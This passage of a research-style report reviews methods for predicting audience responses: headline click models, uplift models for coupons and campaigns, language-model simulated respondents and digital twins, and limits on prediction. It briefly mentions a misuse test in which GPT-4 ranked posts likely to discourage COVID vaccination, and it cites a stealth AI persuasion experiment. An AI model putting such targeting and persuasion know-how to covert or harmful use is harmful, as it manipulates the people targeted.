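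Models can learn something about how people respond to messages even from records that don't come from experiments. The news site Upworthy used to show readers different headlines for the same article at random, and it left an archive of the results. Loghmani trained one model on these comparisons and another on a single headline from each test, as if the site had never experimented. On a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the first model reached 0.82 and the second 0.74. Some of that gap may come from the amount of data, since the second model had only about 26% of the headlines. Larger models did better on both kinds of data, but the gap remained.

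If the confounder is known, a sender can estimate its effect and subtract it before training. Loghmani tried this on simulated data in which a headline's score depended on how positive it was and how popular its subject was, and more popular subjects tended to have gloomier headlines. Ordinary training produced headlines with an average positivity of 0.49, barely above the untrained model's 0.45, while training with the correction raised the average to 0.85. However, Loghmani had built the simulation and so knew what to subtract. A charity that corrects for people giving more in December could still be misled by the effects of a ranking system it knows nothing about.

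### Learning from randomised headlines

Randomised messages avoid most of this trouble. The Upworthy archive is also the main test in the work of Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*. (Political campaigns have archives of their own experiments too.) One of their models describes the click rate of headline j on article i as

$$r_{ij} = \sigma(\alpha_i + \ell(h_{ij}))$$

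where ℓ is the language model's score for the headline, α is the general appeal of the article, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Because α absorbs the appeal of the story, a dull headline gets no credit for sitting above a celebrity scandal.

Jung and An trained on tests from before October 2014 and evaluated on 2,892 later pairs with a clear winner.

| Model | Picked the winner |
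|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, simply asked | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, simply asked | 72.1% |
| 0.6 billion parameters, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| 8 billion parameters, trained on clicks | 87.4% |

In late 2026, a small model with the right data still beat one of the strongest commercial models, partly because readers were less likely to click on headlines with question marks. Claude Opus picked up less than half of this effect, and the untrained 8-billion-parameter model preferred headlines with question marks.

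These were the easier cases, since a third of the later experiments had no clear winner. The best model correctly picked the top headline from all the versions in a test (more than four on average) 47% of the time. All the headlines came from one site between 2013 and 2015.

Results for other behaviours were uneven. On 200 new short videos, a trained model correctly predicted which would get more likes per view 78% of the time, compared with 58% for Claude Sonnet. The two models predicted news clicks equally well when both were given the reader's past clicks. Predictions of watch time were only slightly better than chance. Jung and An warn that these three datasets don't separate the effect of the content from the effects of the creator, the period and the platform's recommendations.

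Other recent results are also mixed. Jung and An cite a 7-billion-parameter model that learned from click logs and predicted shoppers' next actions better than the leading commercial models. Another small model, trained on reactions to recommendations, only matched a leading model on news.

### Uplift models

The headline archive contains no facts about individual readers, so it can't show who responds to what. Uplift models usually take one message or offer and predict how each kind of person will respond with and without it. The difference is the estimated uplift. The simplest method is to withhold the message from a random part of the list, then fit one model to the people who got it and another to those who didn't. For each new person, the sender runs both models and subtracts the second prediction from the first. Small errors in the two models can easily add up to more than the effect,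 so some methods model the difference directly.

Shops use uplift models to decide who gets a discount. In *Jointly Optimizing Debiased CTR and Uplift for Coupons Marketing* (2026), the uplift from a coupon worth q is

$$\Delta(q) = \sigma\big(\sigma^{-1}(p_0) + \eta q\big) - p_0$$

where p₀ is the predicted chance of buying without a coupon and η is the customer's sensitivity to discounts. Take a £2 coupon, let η be 0.2 for everybody, and assume that every buyer uses the coupon.

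| Chance of buying without coupon | With coupon | Uplift | Discounts paid per extra purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.2% | 4.2 pp | £6.74 |
| 50% | 59.9% | 9.9 pp | £12.13 |
| 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 pp | £60.67 |

The coupon has its largest effect on the middle group, but each extra purchase costs the least in the first group, because fewer of those customers would have paid full price anyway. The system chooses the coupon value with the best return for each customer, and sends no coupon if that return is too low.

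An election campaign can use the same method. It telephones a random sample of voters, leaves a similar group alone, and later compares the two. Turnout is easy to measure because American public records show who voted, but they don't show for whom, so a campaign that wants to change minds has to use surveys. The campaign then fits an uplift model to the results and scores every voter on its list.

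When a message aims to raise turnout, the campaign also has to consider whom people will vote for. If the message raises a person's probability of voting by u, and that person would support the candidate with probability s, the expected net gain in a two-way race is u(2s − 1) votes per person. Suppose a reminder raises turnout by 5 pp among 1,000 people, of whom 30% support the candidate. It brings out 50 more voters, 15 for the candidate and 35 against, so the candidate's margin falls by 20 votes.

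An uplift model needs facts about each person recorded before the message went out, a random decision about whether to send it to them, and the outcome. One widely used public dataset, listed in *FunnelCausalNet* (2026), comes from an email experiment with 64,000 customers. Even a sample that large can be too small to detect small effects. When about half of people would respond without the message, an experiment needs roughly 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 1 percentage point. To have the same chance of detecting a 1-point difference in the effect between two equally common types of voter, it needs about 314,000 people in total. The political advertisements that Hewitt and colleagues analysed had average effects of about 1 point, so a campaign that sorts voters into dozens of types will often be fitting its model to noise.

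A new letter also requires a new experiment, because a standard uplift model doesn't take the text of the message as input. The headline models do, but they predict only the average response. A charity with ten letters and five types of supporter would have to estimate 50 separate effects to find out which letter works best on each type.

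## Language models used as simulated audiences

A simulated audience is a language model that a sender prompts or trains to answer as people of a given description would. The model can process a letter it has never seen, so the sender can ask it how people would respond and skip, or at least postpone, the new experiment that an uplift model would need.

### The procedure

The basic method copies a survey experiment:

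1. Write a short profile of a respondent, with details such as age, education, income and politics. Choose the profiles so that their mix matches the real audience.
2. Put a profile in the prompt, followed by the message.
3. Ask a question with fixed answers, such as how likely the person is to donate, from 0 to 100.
4. Record the answer and repeat for hundreds or thousands of profiles.
5. Do the same with a neutral text or no message, as the control condition.
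6. Subtract the average control answer from the average answer after the message.

For n profiles, the simulated effect of message m is

$$\hat\tau(m) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\hat Y_i(m) - \hat Y_i(0)\big]$$

Unlike a real person, a simulated one can both receive a charity's letter and not receive it, because the charity can run the same profile twice in separate sessions. If the answers average 34 with the letter and 31 without it, the simulated effect is 3 points. Using more profiles reduces the random noise in this figure but doesn't correct errors that the model makes for every profile.

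### GPT-4 and 70 real experiments

A 2026 study in *Nature* by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues tested this method on a large scale. They built an archive of 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. They then had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, simulate the participants' answers, and compared the simulated effects with the real ones.

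The two were strongly correlated, and GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, put the correlation at 0.81 for the 156 comparisons in the archive that tested a hypothesis. GPT-4's training data might have included information about some of the experiments, so the *Nature* team separately analysed studies that nobody had published or posted before that data ended, and the correlation remained high. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also did well.

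GPT-4 predicted the sizes of the effects much less accurately. Its estimates were about twice as large as the real effects, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. In a reanalysis, Shao and colleagues found that GPT-4's raw predictions had only 10% less squared error than a forecast of zero for every experiment. When they shrank each study's predictions by a factor estimated from the other studies, the reduction rose to 66%. A charity that relies on the raw predictions could easily send a letter that brings in less in extra donations than it costs to post.

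Shao and colleagues also counted how often GPT-4's prediction matched the human effect to within 0.2 standard deviations, after allowing for uncertainty in both. It matched in 58 of the 156 comparisons. A forecast of zero effect matched in 72, because many of the real effects were small. The better evidence for GPT-4 is the 16 comparisons in which its prediction matched and the zero forecast did not. A simulation that was as noisy as GPT-4 but ignored the messages would have produced between one and two such comparisons.

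Even a high correlation across experiments doesn't guarantee a good choice between messages. Some of the correlation can come from predicting which subjects people change their minds about easily, which doesn't help a charity choose between ten letters about wells. Megastudies, large experiments that test many treatments on the same outcome, are closer to the charity's problem. In the *Nature* study's second archive, which held 15 megastudies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Matching those forecasts may not be impressive, since political practitioners did barely better than chance when Broockman and colleagues asked them to predict which messages would work.

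The team also used the archives to try out GPT-4 for pilot testing, choosing interventions and selecting findings to replicate. Bickley reports that GPT-4 could often distinguish more effective treatments from less effective ones, and that averaging its predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone. GPT-4's accuracy was broadly good across demographic groups but somewhat better for white and Republican samples.

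The misuse test measured whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. A model may refuse to write such posts, but Bickley points out that it could still help someone pick the most harmful existing ones. A safeguard that only stops models from writing harmful messages would not prevent this.

### Field experiments and newer models

Survey experiments are relatively easy for language models to simulate because the message and the answer are both text. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used language models to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments with about 78% accuracy, though accuracy was lower on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. On social media, language model agents prompted with personas have shown modest but real predictive ability (*Persona-prompted LLM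 agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*).

Differences between groups are also harder to predict than averages. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, which are effects that depend on another factor, such as the respondent's age. A sender who wants to match letters to supporters needs to predict interactions.

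Newer models may be able to forecast treatment effects without playing respondents. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans of economics studies and asked them to forecast the effects without web access. The studies' results first became public after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always forecasting zero and 0.035 for forecasting the average effect in the other papers.

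Exaggeration had also mostly disappeared. Vivalt estimated that, for three recent models, the real effects rose by between 0.86 and 0.90 units for each unit increase in the forecasts, where 1 would be ideal. GPT-4's twofold exaggeration corresponds to about 0.5. But the interventions included school phone bans, and the models forecast effects instead of answering as respondents, so Vivalt's study can't show whether a newer simulated audience would also avoid exaggerating the effect of a letter.

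Shao and colleagues tested a simulated audience more directly by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate the participants in two experiments on climate opinion. In one, with 4,003 Americans, the message was that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. The other gave climate-change believers in 11 countries the figure for their own country. Sonnet showed no sign of exaggerating the messages' effects. It matched three of the four effects on human participants' intentions to speak up, although a forecast of zero would have matched all four.

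Sonnet's simulated beliefs were further off. After the message, people's beliefs about what others think moved by 0.351 standard deviations, while Sonnet's moved by 0.065. Sonnet did reproduce the pattern that respondents who had most underestimated other people's support changed the most. Shao and colleagues decided to emphasise the belief result only after seeing it, so it needs replicating. If it replicates, a simulated audience can predict intentions correctly while barely reacting to the message.

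### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model given detailed information about one real person so that it answers as that person would. It might help a sender choose a message for an individual instead of a group.

*Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model's predictions on 301 smokers aged 18 to 30 who wanted to quit. Each had rated ten messages, drawn at random from 124, on five-point scales. Some messages suggested distractions from a craving, while others encouraged the smoker to accept it and let it pass. The researchers gave the model a person's profile, including smoking habits and motivation to quit, along with seven of the messages and the person's ratings of them. The model then predicted the person's ratings of the other three.

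| Exact rating predicted | Quality of content | Help with cravings | Help with quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best digital twin | 49% | 45% | 49% |
| Best language model without the person's past ratings | 39% | 34% | 33% |

Conventional statistical models scored 30% to 38%. When Han and colleagues merged the five ratings into positive, neutral and negative, the best twins were right 66% to 75% of the time. Messages that the twins rated highly got better ratings from real smokers than messages picked at random.

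It's not clear how well the twins could distinguish between messages, though. Some people call everything "very good", and a twin could pick up that habit from a person's seven past ratings. The conventional models were trained on the same ratings, but their only inputs were facts such as age and cigarettes per day, so they could pick up one person's habit only indirectly. A fairer baseline would always predict each person's own average rating. If the twins couldn't predict better than that, they would be no use for choosing between two messages for the same smoker. Han and colleagues also note that a high rating may not lead to a change in behaviour.

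Other twins are based on much more information about each person. Stanford's *AI and Behavioral Science* describes agents that Park and colleagues built from interviews with 1,052 people about their lives. The agents reproduced the participants' answers to a long-running American social survey 85% as accurately as the participants did two weeks later. Han and colleagues cite an estimate that people repeat about 81% of their answers, which would mean the agents matched roughly 69% of them. Agents built from interviews were also more evenly accurate across racial and ideological groups than agents built from demographic descriptions.

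A team at Columbia Business School got a more discouraging result in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*. According to InternetUA's news report on the study, *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), the team gave GPT-4.1 about 128,000 characters on each of 1,784 people, including test results, personality scores and financial decisions, and then asked both the people and their digital twins 164 new questions.

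| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| About 128,000 characters of past answers | 0.748 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| Nothing | 0.734 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 |

The correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was 0.197, compared with 0.145 using demographics alone, so the extra material added only a little. Most of the accuracy came from knowing how people in general answer, and some of Park's 85% must come from this too. Han's seven ratings may have helped more because they were answers to the same questions, on the same scale, about similar messages.

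### Repeated messages and conversations

So far, the simulated person reads one message and answers. Real people often hear from the same sender many times, and they remember whether the last message was honest.

Researchers study this with persuasion games. In a typical game, a travel agent who knows how good a hotel is chooses a review to show a customer. The customer decides whether to book, finds out what the hotel is like, and plays again. A language model can rate how attractive a review sounds, and a cognitive model, such as the learning rule used for choices between buttons, can track the customer's trust.

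Suppose trust starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each stay moves it a fifth of the way towards 1 (good hotel) or 0 (bad hotel). The language model scores a glowing review at 0.9, and the customer weighs trust times score against a cost of 0.3. With b = 3 in the choice rule, the chance of booking starts at 61%. After two bad hotels, trust falls to 0.32 and the same review leads to a booking only 49% of the time. The language model's score is the same in both cases, so the score alone would not predict the drop.

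A sender could instead describe the past stays in the prompt, but Centaur switched only weakly when the better option became the worse one, which is a reason not to rely on that. The learning rule also has faults. For example, people react to rare events later than it predicts. The sender should therefore fit the combined model to real players and check it on travel agents they haven't met.

In a conversation, a single before-and-after score can show that somebody changed their mind, but not when. Belief tracing addresses this by estimating the receiver's belief after every turn. For example, the simulated juror that Wei and colleagues used to train a prosecutor might report a belief in conviction of 0.1 at the start, then 0.3, 0.55, 0.5 and 0.6 after four arguments. The total shift is 0.5, but the third argument seems to have hurt the prosecutor's case.

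The third argument may not have caused the change in belief that followed it, because the second could have set up an objection that only surfaced one turn later. The sender can test this by going back to the point just before the third argument, continuing the conversation many times with and without it, and comparing the final beliefs, which is impossible with a real juror. Asking for each number in a separate copy of the conversation also helps, because a model that has just answered 0.55 may stay close to that answer for consistency. These methods don't correct for a simulated receiver whose beliefs move less than a fifth as far as people's, as Sonnet's did.

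### Objections to simulated respondents

Supporters of simulated respondents see them as a faster and cheaper way to test ideas, such as a company's advertising campaign. Bickley says that people in polling, market research and public consultation increasingly discuss them. The objections apply to these uses as much as to academic ones.

Language models' answers vary too little, a problem that Stanford (2025) lists alongside bias, flattery and poor performance in new settings. Low variation can distort estimates of effects as well as opinions. Suppose a letter raises willingness to give by 2 points. That is an effect of 0.08 standard deviations if real answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, but it would appear as 0.16 if the simulated answers have a standard deviation of 12.5. Making the answers more lifelike is not enough to fix this. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is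 not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, warn against treating realistic answers as proof of accurate effects.

A related fault is stereotyping. According to InternetUA, the personal details in the Columbia study made the twins' answers more like those of a typical member of their demographic group. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views. They understated how long people spend on TikTok and Netflix. They also understated how much people mind targeted advertising, so an advertiser relying on them would expect too few objections.

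Another problem is leakage, which occurs when a model's training data contains the experiment it is supposed to predict. The Columbia twins were generally more rational than the people they copied, and behaved irrationally only where they echoed classic studies from their training data. Ashokkumar's team and Vivalt checked models against unpublished experiments, and their results make it unlikely that leakage explains most of the models' success. Recognising an experiment also doesn't mean that a model knows its result. Sonnet recognised the American climate experiment in all 20 attempts, but when asked without a profile, it never reproduced the experiment's central figure of 79%. Senders should still test a simulated audience on their own unpublished results, because their next letter won't be in the model's training data.

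The results also depend on the prompt and the model. *Simulating Public Opinion* mentions bias from prompts as a known risk of simulated experiments, and in Han's study the choice of model changed accuracy by up to 10 percentage points within the same family of methods. Changing the message can also change who is being simulated. If the profile leaves out income, the model may simulate somebody richer for a letter asking for £500 than for one asking for £5. The comparison then mixes the effect of the request with the effect of a different audience. Shao and colleagues reduced this risk by including each person's earlier survey answers in the profile and using the same profile in both conditions.

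### Combining simulated and real answers

One reply to these objections is to keep some real people in the experiment. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study experiments in which the researcher has predictions for everybody but real answers from only some. The simplest way to combine them is

$$\hat\tau = S_{\text{all}} + (R - S_{\text{real}})$$

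S_all is the simulated effect for the whole sample, R is the real effect among the people who answered, and S_real is the simulated effect for those same people.

Say a charity has 10,000 supporters, sends a new letter to a random half of them, and surveys a random 1,000 of the 10,000. The model predicts an effect of 10 percentage points across the full list and 9 points among the 1,000. The survey shows an effect of 4 points. The combined estimate is 10 + (4 − 9) = 5 points. The model's exaggeration is in both predictions, so it cancels out. This leaves a 1-point adjustment to the survey result, because the 1,000 happened to be people for whom the model predicted a smaller effect. On average over many random samples, the estimate is correct however bad the model is.

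A bad model can still make the estimate noisier, so van Loon and Kanopka also consider estimators that give the predictions less weight. With the best weight, the predictions reduce the variance by at most a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between predicted and real answers. The correlation for the Columbia twins is about 0.2, so adding their predictions to 1,000 real answers would at best give the precision of roughly 1,040 real answers. With a correlation of 0.7, it would give the precision of almost 2,000. Today's twins would therefore save most senders very few interviews.

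This correction also can't help with a letter that no real person has read. The sender then has to use the simulation as a filter, for instance by ranking 100 drafts and testing the top ten on people. Testing a few of the lowest-ranked drafts as well takes little extra work and helps the sender check whether the filter is rejecting good letters.

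## How accurate predictions of behaviour can become

A receiver model that ranks a charity's drafts slightly better than chance is somewhat useful, and a perfect one would be much more so. The accuracy such a model can reach depends on why its predictions go wrong.

### Four sources of error

A prediction about a person can fail because of later chance events, facts nobody measured, too little training data, or a model of the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) looked for such causes by interviewing 40 American families. Other researchers had already tried to predict the school grades of these families' children at age 15 from data collected up to age 9.

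Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4, but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he often played video games. Nobody could have measured that six years earlier. Lola did better than predicted (3.75 against 3.04) with help from a neighbour, her grandparents and an aunt, a network the survey had missed. Hennessey had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, but this answer, the lowest of four options, didn't show that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

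Lundberg and colleagues use a standard formula to split the average squared error of a prediction f(X) into two parts:

$$E\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big] + E\big[(E[Y \mid X] - f(X))^2\big]$$

The first term on the right is the variation among people who look identical in the data, which comes from chance and unmeasured facts. The second is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for those people, which comes from too little data or a wrong model.

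Suppose 10% of a charity's supporters with the same recorded characteristics will give, and a model predicts 14%. The average squared error is 0.0916, of which 0.09 comes from variation among the supporters and only 0.0016 from the model's error, so correcting the model would barely improve its score. But a 4-point error in estimating how much a letter increases giving would be serious, because a 50p letter that brings in £20 gifts breaks even when it raises the giving rate by 2.5 percentage points.

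Better AI mainly reduces the second term. A more flexible model can find the right form, and one already trained on other data needs fewer new cases. AI can't recover a fact that nobody recorded, though it can make recording cheaper, for example by interviewing people. It also can't predict a move to the basement, but a sender can predict over a shorter period, which leaves less time for such events.

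Adding records on more people reduces only the second term. Adding more facts about each person reduces the first term but can increase the second, because the model has to learn about many more combinations of facts.

### Attempts to predict people's lives

The attempt to predict Charles's grades was part of the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020). The researchers gave 160 teams data on 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each. The teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including grades, eviction and a parent losing a job. They saw these outcomes for half the families and predicted them for other families.

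The organisers scored predictions by R², which is 0 for guessing the average every time and 1 for perfect accuracy. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four variables chosen by an expert did only slightly worse. The teams used many methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, so a more sophisticated model would probably not have made much better predictions from the same data.

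*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that the Challenge shows only that predictions of life outcomes are likely to be poor when they use the data typically available. It adds that larger datasets with more informative variables might do better, so the Challenge's scores don't prove that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable.

Two studies from 2026 strengthen that conclusion. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) predicted 484 outcomes for the same families, training up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for the median outcome the procedure improved on a single-variable regression by only 0.01. The more predictable outcomes included some that tend to persist, such as whether the parents were married to each other (0.63) and household income (0.53). The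 study did not test the newest models, which are pretrained on many other tables of data.

Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, tested whether far more data would help. They asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some teams had government records on about 6 million people, and others had a detailed survey with known outcomes for 1,382. Predictions were scored with F1, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted. A perfect score is 1.

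| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Best model using government records | 0.59 |
| Language model trained on government records | 0.57 |
| Best model using the survey | 0.76 |
| Survey, only the questions about wanting children | 0.64 |

Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises the survey model's scores, but that model also made smaller errors than the government-records model when both predicted the same people. Adding records for more than about 100,000 people improved predictions little. Asking people about their plans was more useful than knowing their tax and housing history. A charity might learn more from asking supporters whether they mean to give again than from buying another database.

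Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error was due to chance. They simulated people whose age, relationship and plans fully determined whether they tried for a child, while conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure were random. Even with all the relevant facts, a model scored only 0.86 to 0.94 on simulated data resembling the survey. The best model scored 0.76 on the real data, so biological chance explains only part of its error.

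Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that nobody can know such a ceiling, because error that looks irreducible today may disappear once someone measures something new. Sivak and colleagues accept that some of what they call "luck" may reflect genes or environment, so the true ceiling could be higher. It could also be lower, because they left out luck in jobs and relationships. A sender can use only the data it can get, so the practical ceiling is lower than the true one.

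Responses to messages should be easier to predict in some ways. A charity sending a letter wants to know what will happen in a few weeks, and it often knows what the same person did last time. Lundberg and colleagues name both conditions as possible exceptions to the general unpredictability. But these conditions help much more with predicting who will give than with predicting the letter's effect.

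### Why groups are easier than individuals

Suppose half of a charity's 10,000 supporters each have a 5% chance of giving this month, and the other half each have a 15% chance. A model that assigned every supporter the correct chance would have an R² of only 0.03, the same as Cantrell's median, because it couldn't identify which supporters in each half would give. But it would predict 1,000 gifts in total, and the actual number would fall between about 940 and 1,060 in 95% of months.

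The random error in an average over n people is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation for one person. Here σ is about 0.3, so for 10,000 people the error is about 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. This helps explain why language models could forecast the average results of experiments while digital twins struggled with individuals. Averaging over several questions about one person helps too. In Cantrell's study, scales that combined several answers had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes.

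Averaging cancels errors only if they are independent. If a newspaper reports that the charity's director has stolen money, thousands of supporters may stop giving at once. A model that overestimates how much emotional letters affect everybody will also be wrong about the group.

### What accuracy is worth

A sender who picks one message for everybody needs only the average effects, and doesn't need to predict them perfectly. Suppose the true effects of the possible messages vary with standard deviation s, and the predictions have correlation r with them. Choosing the message with the highest prediction out of k then beats choosing at random by about

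$$\text{gain} \approx r \, s \, e(k)$$

Here e(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The top prediction is on average e(k) standard deviations above the mean prediction. Because predictions are imperfect, only a fraction r of that difference appears in the true effects.

For ten messages, e(k) is 1.54. With s = 1.5 pp, the sender gains about 1.2 pp if r = 0.5 and about 2.0 pp if r = 0.85. Writing 100 messages would raise e(k) only to 2.51, so improving r from 0.5 to 0.85 increases the gain about as much as writing 100 messages instead of ten.

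The correlation must be among the messages the sender is choosing between, so GPT-4's 0.81 across different experiments doesn't qualify.

Hewitt and colleagues analysed an archive of campaign advertising experiments that gives realistic values of s. The original article gave the 2018 figure as 1.5 percentage points, but *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects it to 1.4. "Down-ballot" races are races for offices below the presidency.

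| Races | Average effect | s | Gain from best of ten, r = 0.5 | Gain from best of ten, r = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 down-ballot | 2.3 pp | 1.4 pp | 1.1 pp | 1.8 pp |
| 2020 down-ballot | 1.2 pp | 0.5 pp | 0.4 pp | 0.7 pp |
| 2020 presidential | 0.8 pp | 0.3 pp | 0.2 pp | 0.4 pp |

Even at r = 0.5, choosing the best of ten would make the advertisement roughly 30% to 50% more effective than average.

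Practitioners fall well short of that. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports Broockman and colleagues' finding that practitioners predicted the effects of political messages barely better than chance, although 91% of them had worked directly on messaging. If their predictions correlated with the actual effects at r = 0.1, using the advertisement they predicted would be the best of ten would gain less than 0.1 percentage points in a 2020 down-ballot race. The forecasts in *Politicizing mask-wearing* did correlate with the results, but they exaggerated the effects. This would not have changed the choice of message, because the gain from choosing depends on the ranking, but it does matter when the alternative is to send nothing.

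Experiments have an r of their own, because their results are noisy. For n respondents per advertisement,

$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2/n}}$$

If s = 0.5 pp and individual answers have a standard deviation σ of 25 points, a test needs about 830 people per advertisement to reach r = 0.5 and about 6,500 to reach r = 0.85. The campaigns' archive has roughly 800 respondents per advertisement, so a model with r = 0.5 would be nearly as good as the tests campaigns already buy. Real tests can be somewhat more accurate than this formula suggests if they adjust for respondents' earlier political views. A model with r = 0.85 would save a campaign with ten advertisements from surveying about 65,000 people.

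All these gains were measured in survey answers, which may not translate into behaviour. According to the errata, effects in surveys are about 100 times as large as effects in the field. If differences between advertisements shrink by the same factor, a gain of 0.4 pp becomes about 40 votes per million people. That could decide only a very close election, but a campaign buying the airtime anyway would still want those votes.

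### Is a persuasive message hard to find?

*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) offers a mathematical reason why persuasion takes so much work. In its model, a sender chooses which facts to report from a collection, and a receiver updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. The sender wants to know whether any selection of facts would raise the receiver's belief in a claim to a given level.

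Wojtowicz argues that this problem is NP-complete. This means that checking whether a proposed selection works is easy, but finding one is at least as hard as solving any other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows a method that solves all cases of such problems quickly. Finding a selection is hard because facts interact, so one that helps on its own can hurt when the sender adds another. The difference in difficulty between finding and checking could also explain why people are convinced by arguments they could have worked out from public information but didn't.

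The published proof contains a mistake. It requires a group of sets in which no two overlap, but its condition only ensures that no element belongs to all of them. In the example it constructs, the sender can report every fact.

The conclusion still holds, because the proof can use a different hard problem instead. Suppose each fact settles some of the receiver's doubts but also rules out one of the ways the claim could be true. To raise belief far enough, the sender has to settle every doubt using a limited number of facts. This is the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard.

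The result is a weak limit on real persuasion because it concerns the hardest cases as the number of facts grows. A charity with 30 facts and room for three in a letter has only 4,060 possible selections, and an ordinary computer could score them all with a model of the receiver. The charity also needs only a better letter than its current one, not the best possible letter. Wojtowicz accepts that some cases are easy, such as when a sender has many noisy measurements and can report just the favourable ones. The theorem applies equally to people and machines, so it is no reason to think that AI can't become better at persuasion than people.

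### Effects that don't carry over

A message that works in one place often fails in another, which is a stronger reason to expect lasting limits. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence on nudges. After allowing for publication bias, about 95% of effects should lie between −0.92 and 1.08 standard deviations, so many nudges do nothing or backfire. Making the desired option the default is among the most reliable nudges, but in one study, people given a pre-booked colonoscopy appointment were 22% less likely to attend than people who had to book their own. Szaszi and colleagues conclude that experts can't reliably predict which nudges will work where, partly because the relevant conditions interact and change over time.

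With such a wide spread, s is large, and a sender who could predict the effects would gain a lot. But the spread covers many kinds of nudge and behaviour, and the effects of ten letters from the same charity will differ much less.

Suppose a model predicts last year's effects with correlation r, and last year's effects have correlation c with this year's. If the model knows nothing else about this year, the gain shrinks to

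$$r \, c \, s \, e(k)$$

With r = 0.85 and c = 0.5, the product rc is about 0.43, so a modest new test with r = 0.5 would predict better than an excellent model of last year's audience. Within a single election, c may be fairly high. In a reanalysis published with the campaigns' archive, policy advertisements that did better in one test tended to do better again six months later. But the features that predicted success in 2018 failed to predict it in 2020, so campaigns have to keep collecting data.

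The differences between messages' effects (s) can be smaller in the field than in a survey. Kalla and Broockman's *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* examined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact in American general elections almost always fails to persuade meaningful numbers of voters. If every message has an effect near zero, even perfectly predicting which one works best gains almost no persuasion. AI can face the same problem, as the title of a recent field experiment indicates: *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026).

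### Audiences and rivals that adapt

Persuasion also changes how people respond to later persuasion. Many have learned to ignore banner advertisements, and a traveller who books two bad hotels because of glowing reviews will trust the next review less. A receiver model trained on earlier reactions will overestimate how well such techniques work until it is trained on newer data.

How much of a technique's advantage a sender loses over time depends on how quickly the sender can update. If a technique loses half its advantage every six months, a charity that tests a letter in March and posts it in December would keep about 35% of the advantage it measured. A platform that retrains its model every day would keep nearly all of it. The campaigns' survey experiments can't be used to measure the actual rate of decay, because respondents answer straight after viewing an advertisement.

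Rivals can cancel a sender's gains without making the sender's predictions less accurate. Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* reports that the company ran tests for "the overwhelming majority" of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025. This is the vendor's own claim, but it suggests that testing is now routine. If two opponents each gain 0.4 percentage points by choosing better advertisements, neither gets ahead, but a campaign that stopped testing would fall 0.4 points behind.

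Some messages should keep working when everyone knows the technique. A student who understands why the college sends reminders can still forget the deadline, so a text message will still help. By contrast, a fake countdown clock on a shopping site stops working on anyone who reloads the page and sees it restart.

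## Training and selecting messages to raise a chosen metric

A sender can use predictions and test results to choose among finished messages or to change the program that writes them. The table lists the main methods, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What goes in | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Finished messages and responses to them | Which message the sender uses |
| Bandit algorithm | The same, with responses arriving continuously | The share of people who get each message |
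| Prompting | Written instructions | The instructions, but not the model |
| Imitation | Successful messages or conversations | The writing model |
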